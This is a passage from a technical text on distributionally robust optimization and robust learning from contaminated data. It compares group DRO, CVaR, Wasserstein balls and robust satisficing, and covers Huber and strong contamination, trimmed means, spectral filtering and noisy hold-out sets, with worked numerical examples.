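| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the common type | 40% | 60% |
| Error on the rare type | 90% | 10% |
| Average error | 45% | 55% |
| Worst 10%, any examples | 100% | 100% |
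| Worst 10%, by type of applicant | 90% | 60% |

Under either rule, an unrestricted opponent can select a tenth of the data that consists entirely of errors. If the opponent must select data by type, the error rate under rule 2 can't exceed 60%. Rule 2 is therefore the better choice under the restricted objective, even though its average error is higher.

This avoids the formula min(1, e/α) only if labels are uncertain given the input. If every input has one correct label, a deterministic classifier's expected loss at an input is either 0 or 1, and the formula applies again. Duchi and colleagues therefore also use the distances between inputs. They assume that the expected loss changes smoothly across inputs, which prevents the opponent from giving very different weights to nearby inputs and, in effect, places them in loose groups.

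Ordinary CVaR can also go wrong in regression. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the same work by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, fits a line through the origin to data in which 85% of the points have positive inputs and very noisy labels. The other 15% have negative inputs and noiseless labels that follow a line with the opposite slope. ERM fits the majority and has a high loss on the minority. Ordinary CVaR does not correct this, because the largest losses mostly come from noise in the majority. The input-only version averages out the noise and finds a flatter line that works for both groups.

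Estimating the expected loss at each input is difficult when there is only one outcome to observe, as with a person's medical history. It is fairly easy when several annotators label the same image. The covariate shift assumption can also be wrong. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. If income and location also matter and the data omit them, the relation between type of crime and reoffending may differ between groups.

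### Wasserstein balls

All the sets described so far reweight the data and never add new inputs. A Wasserstein ball lets the opponent move examples instead, with a limit on the average distance they travel. A common version forbids any change of label:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases}\|x - x'\| & \text{if } y = y'\\ \infty & \text{if } y \ne y'\end{cases}$$

For some models this produces a familiar method. Suppose the model is linear, with parameters θ and score θᵀx, and its loss is the logistic loss, the hinge loss or the absolute error. These losses change by at most 1 when the score changes by 1. If the inputs can take any values, the worst-case loss in a ball of radius ρ, as Blanchet and colleagues report, is exactly

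$$\max_{Q:\ W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i \;+\; \rho\,\|\theta\|_*$$

The dual norm ‖θ‖∗ is the most the score can change when the input moves by one unit. Moving an input a distance d therefore raises its loss by at most d‖θ‖∗. Since the average distance is at most ρ, the average loss rises by at most ρ‖θ‖∗, and the opponent can get arbitrarily close to this limit.

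For example, suppose a model predicts 2x, its loss is the absolute error, and ρ is 0.1. The opponent moves each x by 0.1 in the direction that makes the error larger, so every error grows by 0.2.

The extra term penalizes large parameters, a method known as norm regularization that statisticians have long used against overfitting. With squared loss and squared distances, a similar calculation produces the square-root LASSO, an established regression method. So a developer who trains a linear model with one of these penalties is already solving a Wasserstein DRO problem, whether or not the ball contains a plausible target.

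There is no exact formula of this kind for neural networks, so training usually approximates the opponent by moving each input a few small steps in the direction that increases its loss, then updating the model on the moved inputs. Hanselle and colleagues compared this form of Wasserstein DRO with KL reweighting and ERM on photographs degraded by blur, noise, weather effects and digital artefacts. They used clean photographs both to train the models and to choose settings. The error on degraded photographs was 25.1% for ERM, 19.5% for Wasserstein DRO and 26.0% for KL reweighting. This fits the difference between the two uncertainty sets, since reweighting sharp photographs cannot produce a blurred one.

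In an experiment with a reward model trained on helpfulness and tested on harmlessness, Wasserstein DRO reduced the error from 49.0% to 40.1%, while KL reweighting left it almost unchanged at 49.2%. Adding random noise to the training inputs did slightly better than Wasserstein DRO, at 38.8%, so perturbing inputs can help even when the perturbations are not chosen to be the worst case.

A Wasserstein ball contains targets in which many inputs have moved a little or a few have moved a long way. It handles large changes in group shares poorly. If groups A and B are a distance d apart, raising B's share from 5% to 50% means moving 45% of the data that far, so the radius must be at least 0.45d. A ball that large also contains distributions in which every example has moved nearly halfway to the other group.

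If the cost of changing a label is infinite, the ball contains no label shift, because the share of each label has to stay the same. Each example also keeps its label when it moves, so with a large radius the opponent can turn a picture of a cat into one that anybody would call a dog, and the answer "dog" still counts as an error. A finite cost allows label shift, but it also allows targets with wrong labels.

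### Conservatism and narrower sets

Enlarging an ambiguity set never lowers the worst-case loss and often raises it. If the larger set includes implausible distributions, they can influence the choice of model, which may then do worse on the targets that could actually occur. Robust methods with this fault are called conservative. Group DRO can have the same fault if its ambiguity set includes a target consisting entirely of a group that will always be rare.

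In the two-group example, model 2 is better only when B makes up more than about 9% of the target. Full group DRO allows B any share up to 100% and picks model 2. If the developer knows that B will never exceed 8%, the worst-case errors are about 5.8% for model 1 and 6.3% for model 2, so model 1 is better.

*TPO* (2026) similarly limits group weights to part of their full range when training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It also allows small perturbations within each group. This protects against a moderate change in the mix of groups combined with small changes within them, a combination that group DRO alone does not cover.

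Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, narrow the Wasserstein ball by dividing the space of outcomes into regions and limiting movement in each one. An ordinary ball limits only total movement, so the opponent can use all of it in one place. In their simulations, the regional limits can lead to better decisions than an ordinary ball, particularly when a decision depends on what happens in one part of the space.

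*Conformal-DRO* (2026) starts from conformal prediction, which constructs regions that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. Nested regions divide the possible outcomes into shells, and less plausible shells have larger penalties. The opponent may put probability on any shell as long as the average penalty stays within a limit. It can therefore put probability on outcomes that never occurred in the data, but not much on very implausible ones.

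Another approach uses generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) argues that a good set of distributions should reach beyond the existing data, stay realistic and keep the optimization manageable. Divergence balls don't reach beyond the existing data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) adds that simplified Wasserstein sets can be unrealistic, because they may include many distributions inconsistent with the data. However, a generative model learns what is realistic from the training data, so it may rule out a target that is unusual but real.

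All of these methods reduce conservatism by assuming more about the target. A narrower set of targets is an improvement only if the targets it leaves out are implausible, and the training data cannot establish that.

### From the target to the set

The choice of objective should start from what the developer knows about how the target can differ from the training data. *DRO* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) presents a Python library with 14 formulations, including Wasserstein balls, several divergences and versions of CVaR limited to shifts in the inputs or in Y given X. The library makes it easy to try several formulations, but comparing them fairly still requires validation data that resemble the target.

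| What the developer knows | Suitable objective | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The group shares in the target | ERM with examples reweighted to those shares; no ambiguity set needed | Changes within groups |
| The groups, but not their future shares | Group DRO | Changes within groups; new groups |
| The groups and limits on their shares | Group DRO with restricted weights | Shares outside the limits; changes within groups |
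| The target is an unknown subpopulation with the same relation of label to input | CVaR restricted to inputs | Shifts in Y given X; new inputs |
| The target is an unknown subpopulation, the relation of label to input may differ, and the task is regression | CVaR or another divergence ball | New inputs |
| Inputs will change slightly, as with blur or sensor noise | Wasserstein ball | Large changes in group shares; label shift, if labels are fixed |
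| Inputs will be of a new kind, or the labelling rule will change in an unknown way | None of these; collect labelled examples from the target | |

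## Measuring a robust model by its loss on the target

A DRO method minimizes worst-case loss over an ambiguity set, but the trained model will be used on a single distribution, P_target, which is either one member of that set or lies outside it. A developer who judges the model by its worst-case loss may therefore misjudge its loss on the target. Researchers use three measures of a trained model, which can rank the same models differently. We assume for now that the training data are clean, so P_train equals P_clean and only the target differs.

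### Three kinds of excess loss

Each measure subtracts the lowest value that any model in the class F can reach. If no model in F can get below 20% error on a set of blurred X-rays, a model with 22% error has an excess of 2 points, and the other 20 come from the difficulty of the images.

The excess loss on the training distribution shows how close the learner came to the best model for the distribution that produced its data:

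$$R_{P_{\text{train}}}(f) - \min_{g \in F} R_{P_{\text{train}}}(g)$$

It includes the harm from overfitting but not the harm from shift. The worst-case excess loss shows how close the model comes to the best possible guarantee over an ambiguity set U around P_train:

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(f) - \min_{g \in F}\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(g)$$

The target excess loss shows how much loss on the target a better choice of model would have avoided:

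$$R_{P_{\text{target}}}(f) - \min_{g \in F} R_{P_{\text{target}}}(g)$$

An example adapted from *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) shows how much the three can differ. An instrument's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two candidate models are a brittle one, with a loss of 0 on readings below 1 and 100 on readings of 1 or more, and a steady one, with a loss of 1 on every reading. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.01.

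The opponent raises the brittle model's expected loss the most by moving the highest 14.1% of readings up to 1. These readings move about 0.07 on average, which uses the full radius, and the expected loss rises to 14.1. Two possible targets are each exactly 0.01 from P_train. In one, the instrument reads 2% too high, so readings run from 0 to 1.02. In the other, it reads 2% too low, so they run from 0 to 0.98.

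| Excess loss | Brittle model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| On the training distribution | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case over the ball | 13.1 | 0 |
| On the target, readings 2% too high | 0.96 | 0 |
| On the target, readings 2% too low | 0 | 1 |

ERM always picks the brittle model here, because no training example reaches 1. Lee and Raginsky argue that the worst-case measure is natural when conditions may drift, since it makes the learner reject models that are very sensitive to small changes. But if the instrument drifts downwards, the brittle model is better, and neither of the first two measures can show which way it will drift.

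The steady model's worst-case excess is 0, yet its excess on one of the targets is 1. A worst-case excess of 0 means only that no other model has a lower worst case. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses a different criterion, which subtracts the lowest attainable loss separately for each distribution before taking the maximum:

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\Big[R_Q(f) - \min_{g \in F} R_Q(g)\Big]$$

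This quantity, the worst-case regret, is 13.1 for the brittle model and 1 for the steady one. It is an upper bound on the excess loss on every target in the set. The choice between the two criteria matters most when some distributions are hard for every model. Suppose model X has 40% error on smudged scans and 30% on clear ones, while model Y has 42% and 2%. X has the lower worst-case error, because both models do worst on smudged scans. Y has the lower worst-case regret, at 2 points against 28 for X. A paper that reports "worst-case excess loss" should therefore give the formula.

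Until recently, most DRO theory concerned the first two measures. Blanchet and colleagues describe guarantees on the training distribution when the radius shrinks as the sample grows, to protect against overfitting, and worst-case guarantees when the radius is fixed, to protect against shift. They remark that the worst-case criterion still looks too conservative in practice. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess loss on the target distribution in their 2026 paper on robust learning under distributional shifts.

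### Bounds for ERM and DRO

Let D be the Wasserstein-1 distance between P_train and P_target. Li and colleagues assume that examples and losses are bounded and that every model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between examples. The 0-1 loss violates the last assumption because it jumps at the decision boundary, so the bounds apply to smooth losses such as the logistic loss, but not directly to error rates.

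For ERM, the bound has three terms and holds with high probability:

$$\text{target excess loss} \;\le\; L D \;+\; (R^*_{\text{train}} - R^*_{\text{target}}) \;+\; \text{statistical error}$$

Here R* is the lowest loss that any model in F can reach on a distribution. The proof has three steps. First, moving from P_train to P_target raises the model's expected loss by at most LD, the sensitivity to shift. Second, ERM's loss on P_train exceeds R*_train by at most the statistical error, which is small with enough data. Third, subtracting R*_target from the loss on the target gives the excess loss.

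The middle term is the environment gap. It is negative if the target is harder than the training distribution even for the best model, and positive if the target is easier. It doesn't depend on the learning method, so it cancels when a developer compares methods.

The bound for DRO with a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ has a smaller shift term and an added penalty:

$$L\max(0,\ D-\rho) \;+\; \Lambda_\rho \;+\; (R^*_{\text{train}} - R^*_{\text{target}}) \;+\; \text{statistical error}$$

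The first term depends only on the part of the shift that lies outside the ball, so it is zero if the ball contains the target. The robustness penalty, Λ_ρ, accounts for guarding against the whole ball. It is the most that the expected loss of the best model for P_train can rise within the ball, and this rise is at most Lρ.

Suppose L is 1, the shift is 0.3 and the radius is 0.2, so the shift term is 0.1. If the penalty is 0.05, the two terms add up to 0.15, compared with 0.3 for ERM. If the penalty is at its ceiling of 0.2, they add up to 0.3, the same as for ERM. Increasing the radius reduces the shift term until the ball reaches the target. Beyond that point, it can only increase the penalty.

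### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing (RS), which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023, has no ambiguity set. The developer chooses a reference value τ, a loss that would be acceptable on the training data. The method then looks for the model whose loss rises above τ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data:

$$\min_{f \in F,\ k \ge 0}\ k \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_Q(f) \le \tau + k\,W_1(Q, \hat P)\ \text{ for every distribution } Q$$

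The smallest possible k is called the fragility, k_τ. If a retailer's best stocking plan would have cost 100 a day on past demand, the retailer might accept 105 and look for the plan whose cost grows least as demand changes. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* that an acceptable cost like this is easier to interpret than a distance between distributions.

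τ must be at least ERM's average training loss, because the constraint has to hold when Q equals P̂. The tolerance, γ, is the amount by which τ exceeds that loss. Li, Xu and Zhan also show that the fragility is at most L. The ERM model already meets the constraint with k = L, so the best model needs a k no larger than that.

The bound of Li and colleagues for RS is

$$k_\tau D \;+\; \gamma \;+\; (R^*_{\text{train}} - R^*_{\text{target}}) \;+\; \text{statistical error}$$

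DRO subtracts the radius from the distance, while RS multiplies the whole distance by a smaller number. In the following table, L is 1, DRO has a radius of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.05, and RS has a fragility of 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.05. The entries exclude the environment gap and the statistical error.

| Shift | ERM | DRO | RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
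| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Without a shift, both robust methods have a higher bound than ERM. Once the shift exceeds the radius, DRO's advantage over ERM stays at 0.15, while RS's keeps growing.

### Upper bounds and actual losses

A smaller upper bound on the loss does not guarantee a smaller loss. Li and colleagues give an example in which every training example is z = 1 and a model with parameter θ between 0 and 1 has loss |1 − θz|. ERM picks θ = 1, which brings the training loss to zero. The worst-case loss in a ball of radius ρ is 1 − θ + ρθ, so DRO also picks θ = 1 for any radius below 1, and the two methods have the same loss on every target. The penalty is at its maximum here, which cancels the reduction in the shift term whenever the target lies outside the ball.

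With a tolerance of 0.6, RS gives θ = 0.4 instead. If every target example is z = 2, RS has a loss of 0.2, while ERM and DRO have a loss of 1. If every target example is z = 0.5, RS has a loss of 0.8, while ERM and DRO have a loss of 0.5. Whether RS does better than ERM and DRO depends on the direction of the shift, but the bounds include only its size.

Another, more general reason for caution about the DRO bound is that, apart from the statistical error, it also holds for the best model for P_train. That model's loss on any distribution in the ball is at most R*_train + Λ_ρ, and moving from the nearest distribution in the ball to the target adds at most L(D − ρ). If ERM has enough data to find this model, its target excess loss has the same limit as DRO's. In the numerical example, ERM's figure would then fall from 0.3 to 0.15, the same as DRO's. A low penalty means that the best model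 for P_train is not very sensitive to shift. DRO can still help if several models fit the training data about equally well and ERM picks a fragile one.

The statistical errors are also large. They all shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as much data. This improves on the earlier analysis by Li, Xu and Zhan, in which halving the error in ten dimensions would take about 1,000 times as much. But the constants are high. The error for DRO includes 72L/√n times the largest possible distance between two examples. If L and that distance are both 1, this term is 0.72 with 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 52 million. The bounds are useful for seeing how shift, radius and tolerance trade off, but they don't predict a model's loss.

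### Choosing the radius from partial knowledge of the shift

Blanchet and colleagues call choosing a radius under shift "not purely a statistical problem", because it also depends on how much risk the decision maker will accept. Li and colleagues consider two kinds of outside knowledge that can help with this choice.

In the first case, the developer knows the size of the shift, D, but not its direction. With DRO, the developer can set the radius to D, so that the ball just reaches the target and the shift term vanishes. For RS, Li and colleagues set τ to the ERM model's worst-case loss over a ball of the same radius. The two penalties are then about equal in large samples, but the RS bound still includes a shift term of k_τD, so the DRO bound is smaller.

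In the second case, the developer knows the direction of the shift but not its size. For example, a retailer may expect demand to rise without knowing by how much. The developer guesses a size, which gives a provisional target. The DRO radius is the distance from P_train to this target, and τ is the ERM model's loss on the provisional target.

If the guess is much too small, RS has the lower bound. Its shift term is no larger than DRO's when ρ/D is at most 1 − k_τ/L. With a fragility of 0.4 and L equal to 1, the guess must be at most 60% of the true distance. If the guess is right or too large, DRO's shift term is zero, but its penalty is typically larger because it covers every direction, while RS's covers only the expected one. Neither bound is then lower in general. If the expected direction is the worst one, this difference between the penalties disappears and DRO has the advantage, unless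 the guess is much too small.

Unlabelled examples from the target can help estimate the size. Lee and Raginsky compute the Wasserstein distance between the training inputs and the target inputs, then add a margin for sampling error in each set. This relies on the strong assumption that the shift moves each input to a new position, as sensor drift might, and that the input keeps its label probabilities. If only the relation between inputs and labels changed, the estimated distance would be about zero. The margin also shrinks slowly with sample size when inputs have many dimensions. Lee and Raginsky's bound on the target excess loss is 2L times the radius, plus statistical error. ERM satisfies a bound of the same form, because the environment gap is at most LD.

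Past cases are another source of evidence. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses one model to predict the distribution at the centre of the ball and another to predict the radius. A calibration step on separate data then adjusts the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. In experiments on stocking decisions and investment portfolios, this could make the ball more reliable, but it did not necessarily reduce the radius or improve decisions.

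### Two simulations of stocking decisions

Li and colleagues tested their rules for choosing ρ and τ in two simulations. The first is a newsvendor problem, in which a seller must stock two products before seeing demand. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. Demand for each product has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the seller can stock at most 105 units in total.

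With an ordinary Wasserstein ball, DRO would order the same amounts as ERM here. The opponent can always add demand that the seller cannot meet, which raises the worst-case cost of every order by the same amount. Li and colleagues therefore restricted both robust methods to normal distributions with a different mean.

When the methods were given the size of the shift but not its direction, Li and colleagues drew 500 random directions for each size. DRO generally had lower losses than RS, as the bounds suggest. RS generally did worse than ERM, and its losses grew with the size of the shift. DRO had lower losses than ERM in some directions and higher losses in others, but the improvements were larger. DRO ordered more of product 2, because shortages of it are expensive. This helped if demand for product 2 rose and hurt if the increase was mainly in product 1.

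In the opposite case, the methods used the shift's true direction but a guessed size. The true shift was 16 units, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times as much. Total mean demand after such a shift was at least 116 units, above the 105 the seller could stock, so stocking more of one product meant stocking less of the other.

| | Demand rises mainly for product 2 | Demand rises mainly for product 1 |
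|---|---|---|
| Guess far too small | Both robust methods can beat ERM, and RS can beat DRO | DRO is close to ERM and sometimes slightly better |
| Guess too large | DRO does better than RS, but its losses rise as the guess grows | RS quickly becomes worse than ERM, and DRO also falls behind with very large guesses |

In the second simulation, ten stores each order stock in advance at 5, 10 or 20 per unit, depending on the experiment. Once demand is known, the stores can move stock between them or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Mean demand per store is 20 in the training data and higher in the target. Again, each method is given the direction of the shift and uses a guess of its size.

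When the guess was too small, both robust methods generally had lower average costs than ERM, which ordered too little. RS had lower costs than DRO when the guess was far too small. When the guess was too large, RS ordered more and more stock and could end up worse than ERM. The results for DRO depended on the price of advance orders. At a price of 5, it quickly stocked so much that it spent almost nothing on emergency orders and transfers, and any further stock was wasted. It then did much worse than both ERM and RS. At a price of 20, it ordered more cautiously and could beat RS.

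RS had a lower 95th percentile of total cost than DRO for most guesses, even in some settings where DRO had a competitive average. A retailer who could not survive a very costly day might therefore prefer RS.

In both simulations, the robust methods could do worse than ERM even though the shift was real and they had correct information about it. A developer who trains a robust model should therefore also train an ERM model and compare the two on the target. The simulated demand distributions were simple and known, so the rankings may not hold on real data.

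### What one target test can show about the worst case

Someone who wants a worst-case guarantee may object to testing on the target, because the guarantee covers every distribution in the ambiguity set and a target-matched test set samples only one of them. On this view, the test result can neither confirm nor refute the guarantee.

The first half of the objection is correct, since the brittle model has zero loss when the instrument reads 2% too low but a worst-case loss of 14.1 in the same ball. The second half is wrong if the target belongs to the set, because the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on any member. Suppose a developer promises a loss of at most 0.25, but the model has a loss of 0.31 on a large test set matched to the target. Either the promise is false or the target lies outside the ambiguity set, and in both cases users cannot rely on the promise for this target.

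A single test can also put an upper limit on the worst case. Any two distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, since each is within ρ of the centre. Lee and Raginsky use this to show that, for any Q in the ball,

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; \max_{Q' \in \mathcal{U}} R_{Q'}(f) \;\le\; R_Q(f) + 2L\rho$$

If L is 1, the radius is 0.05 and the expected loss on the target is 0.12, the worst-case loss is between 0.12 and 0.22. With a radius of 0.2, the upper limit is 0.52, which may be too high to be useful. The developer also needs a value for L, and for a neural network the provable value can be very large. To get a tighter bound, the developer has to search the set for the distribution on which the finished model does worst.

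A developer with one known target, however, used the worst case only to prepare for uncertainty. Once labelled examples from that target are available, the loss on them should be the main result. A high loss on another distribution in the ambiguity set matters only if the model may be used on that distribution.

The worst-case loss should be the main result if the developer promises performance over a whole set of conditions, or if nobody can sample the target. The report should then state the set and its radius, because readers can't interpret the worst-case loss without them. Every report should also include the loss on a random hold-out as a secondary figure. This loss shows whether the model learned its original task. Comparing it with the loss for ERM shows how much performance under the old conditions the developer gave up for robustness.

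A test set measures a model's loss but not its excess loss, because the lowest attainable loss is unknown. Models can still be compared on the same target. If ERM has a loss of 0.31 and DRO has a loss of 0.26, their target excess losses also differ by 0.05, whatever the minimum is. To estimate how much the robust model could improve, the developer can train a reference model from the same class on a large, separate set of target data. The reference model may not reach the minimum, so the difference between its loss and the robust model's loss may understate the target excess loss.

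## Learning from poisoned data and testing on clean data

In the comparison of ERM, DRO and robust satisficing, the training data were clean and the target had changed. In the opposite case, the target stays at P_clean, but errors or an attacker have changed the training data. The developer wants a low loss on P_clean, and a very good fit to P_train can mean that the model has fit the corruption.

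Suppose planted examples come from a distribution N and make up a share ε of the training distribution. The expected loss on P_train is then

$$R_{P_{\text{train}}}(f) = (1-\varepsilon)\,R_{P_{\text{clean}}}(f) + \varepsilon\,R_N(f)$$

ERM minimizes the total loss over all examples, so it fits planted examples at the expense of clean ones whenever doing so lowers the total. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) contrasts the usual aim of learning theory, which is to fit all the data as well as possible, with the aim of robust learning, which is to fit only the uncorrupted part.

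If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the harm from poisoning is limited. The best model for P_clean, f*, has a training loss of at most (1 − ε)R(f*) + ε, where R is the loss on P_clean. With unlimited data, ERM's model has a training loss no higher than that bound and no lower than (1 − ε) times its own clean loss. Dividing by 1 − ε shows that its clean loss exceeds that of f* by at most ε/(1 − ε), or 5.3 percentage points when ε is 5%. However, the whole increase may fall on one small group of users. With an unbounded loss such as squared error, the harm has no such limit.

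### Three models of contamination

How much damage an adversary can do depends on what the adversary may change and when. Statisticians have studied Huber's model since the 1960s. In this model the adversary chooses a noise distribution N and mixes it in:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon N$$

The adversary can add examples but cannot remove genuine ones, and has to choose N without seeing the sample.

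Total-variation contamination allows any training distribution with TV(P_clean, P_train) ≤ ε. The adversary still acts without seeing the sample, but can now remove probability from some examples as well as add it to others.

Under strong contamination, an adversary alters the sample itself. The adversary inspects n examples drawn from P_clean and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary examples. The learner gets the altered sample in no particular order.

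With a fair coin and an ε of 10%, a Huber adversary can move the probability of heads anywhere between 45% and 55%, and a total-variation adversary can move it between 40% and 60%. A strong adversary sees the actual tosses before changing them. If 100 tosses gave 56 heads, it could turn ten tails into heads and produce a sample with 66. The advantage of seeing the sample shrinks as the sample grows. The University of Washington lecture notes *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) treat the total-variation and strong models as essentially equivalent for nearly all results in the field.

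Replacing examples can still produce distributions that adding them cannot. If someone changes every label in a group that makes up 5% of the data, the original pairs of input and label vanish from P_train, although the total variation distance is only 0.05. Huber's model cannot describe this change for any ε below 1, because it always keeps a share 1 − ε of every kind of clean example. The model describes junk pages added to a collection of web text well, but systematic mislabelling poorly.

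### Medians and trimmed means

Most of the theory starts with estimating a mean. Mean estimation is relevant to learning more broadly because training usually averages the adjustments computed from individual examples. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that an efficient robust mean estimator can serve as a component in robust versions of many learning methods, including linear regression.

In one dimension, the median is the middle value after sorting. Suppose the clean values are normal with standard deviation σ. However extreme the planted values are, they can shift the middle by at most a share ε of the ranks. The median therefore stays below the (1/2 + ε) quantile of the clean data, which for small ε is about 2.5εσ above the true mean. The University of Washington's introductory lecture shows that a sample size of order 1/ε² is enough for the median to fall within this distance of the true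 mean with high probability.

If a tenth of the values in a very large sample are 1,000 and the rest are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sample mean is 100 and the median is about 0.14. An adversary who replaces the lowest tenth of the genuine values with 1,000, instead of adding to them, can raise the median to about 0.25. If planted values can make up half of the sample, no estimator can guarantee an accurate result.

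The median works here because a normal distribution is symmetric. If most insurance customers claim nothing and a few claim a lot, the median claim is zero and the mean is not, even with no contamination. When the learner knows only that the clean variance is at most σ², a better choice is the trimmed mean, a simple relative of the min-min methods:

1. Sort the values.
2. Remove the highest 2ε share and the lowest 2ε share.
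3. Average what remains.

Chebyshev's inequality implies that very few clean values lie further from the mean than a constant times σ/√ε. Trimming removes more values from each end than the adversary could have planted, so any planted value that survives lies within roughly that distance of the mean. If a share ε of the values are each wrong by about σ/√ε, they move the average by about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. Trimming also discards genuine extreme values, which adds an error of the same order, and sampling error adds about σ/√n.

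With 1% contamination, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1, so the guaranteed error under the weaker assumption is ten times as large as for normal data, ignoring constant factors.

### Spectral filtering

Neither method works well when each example has many measurements. Suppose each example has 10,000 measurements, independent and normal with standard deviation 1. Genuine examples are then about √10,000 = 100 from the mean. If a fraction ε = 1% of the examples are planted at that same distance but all in one direction, none of them is unusually far from the mean, but together they move it by 0.01 × 100 = 1. Taking the median of each measurement separately can produce an error of about the same size. Each median can be wrong by about ε, and over d measurements these errors combine to a distance of about ε√d, which is again 1. An older estimator, the Tukey median, avoids this growth, but computing it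 is NP-hard in general and so impractical in many dimensions.

The planted examples are conspicuous as a group, however. Along their common direction they add 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the variance, where clean data would have a variance of 1. Spectral filtering looks for such directions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomized version:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current examples.
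2. Find the direction in which the examples vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and set every score outside the highest ε share to zero.
5. Remove each example with a probability proportional to its score, then go back to step 1.

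Every round removes at least the highest-scoring example, so the procedure eventually ends. It removes some genuine examples, but on average it removes at least as many planted ones. It may leave planted examples that point in many different directions, but these do little harm because their effects on the mean mostly cancel.

| Method | Assumption about clean data | Error, apart from constant factors |
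|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | Any | Unlimited |
| Median, one dimension | Normal | εσ |
| Trimmed mean, one dimension | Variance at most σ² | σ√ε |
| Median of each measurement, d dimensions | Normal, variance 1 in every direction | Up to ε√d |
| Spectral filtering, d dimensions | Normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Spectral filtering, d dimensions | Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε |

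The errors for filtering do not grow with the number of dimensions d, but the number of samples it needs does. Filtering needs on the order of d/ε² samples for normal data and, up to logarithmic factors, d/ε when only the variance is bounded. In the example with 10,000 measurements, the rate for filtering is about 0.02, compared with 1 for the separate medians.

These guarantees depend on step 3, which requires knowing how much clean data vary. Like trimming, the filter can delete a genuine minority if its members all differ from the rest of the data in the same way.

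### Why some error remains with unlimited data

More data does not remove the part of these errors that depends on ε. The proof needs only two possible clean distributions that contamination can make identical.

Suppose ε is 1% and the clean variance is known to be at most 1. One possible clean distribution always gives 0. Another gives 0 with probability 99% and 10 with probability 1%, so its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99. If 1% of the training data are 10s, the learner cannot determine whether they came from the second distribution or a Huber adversary added them to data from the first. It has to give the same estimate of the mean in both cases, so the estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. For a general ε, a similar pair of distributions has means √ε apart, so no estimator can improve on the rate of the trimmed mean.

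For normal data, the argument uses two normal distributions whose means differ by a small multiple of ε. According to the University of Washington lecture notes, a difference of εσ gives a total variation distance of about 0.4ε. Two such distributions overlap so much that an adversary can make them identical by mixing different noise into each. An error of order ε, which the median achieves, is therefore the best possible here too.

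The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Suppose one sender accounts for 5% of all email, and every message from this sender has the label "legitimate" in the training data. The labels may be right, or an adversary who can alter 5% of the examples may have changed them all from "spam". A filter that follows the labels misclassifies 5% of all email if the adversary changed them, and a filter that reverses them misclassifies 5% if they are right. Tossing a coin for each of the sender's messages misclassifies 2.5% of all email on average in either case, and no method can guarantee a lower error. A few messages from this sender with trustworthy labels would show which case is true.

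### When the hold-out is contaminated too

A random hold-out cannot supply those trustworthy labels, because it comes from P_train. How badly it misleads depends on the pattern of the errors.

Suppose there are K classes, and each label in the hold-out flips with probability η to one of the other K − 1 classes, chosen at random. A model with true accuracy a gets credit for a correct prediction if the label did not flip. It also gets credit for a wrong prediction if the label happened to flip to the same wrong class. Its measured accuracy is

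$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\,\frac{\eta}{K-1}$$

With ten classes and η = 0.4, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 54%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores about 49%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks first, as it does whenever η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% here. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6 and the scores are noisier, so telling the models apart takes about six times as many examples if each model is tested on its own sample. A developer who knows η, perhaps from having experts re-label a random sample, can solve the formula for a to recover the true accuracy.

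This assumes that the label flips are independent of the input. Suppose instead that every label in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data has changed to a particular wrong answer, in both the training data and the hold-out set.

| | Accuracy on the contaminated hold-out | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Model that is always correct | 95% | 100% |
| Model that learned the poison | 100% | 95% |

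The ranking now reverses, even though only one label in twenty is wrong, compared with two in five in the uniform case. Whether a test set can rank models therefore depends much less on the overall rate of label errors than on whether a model can learn them.

### Label errors in standard test sets

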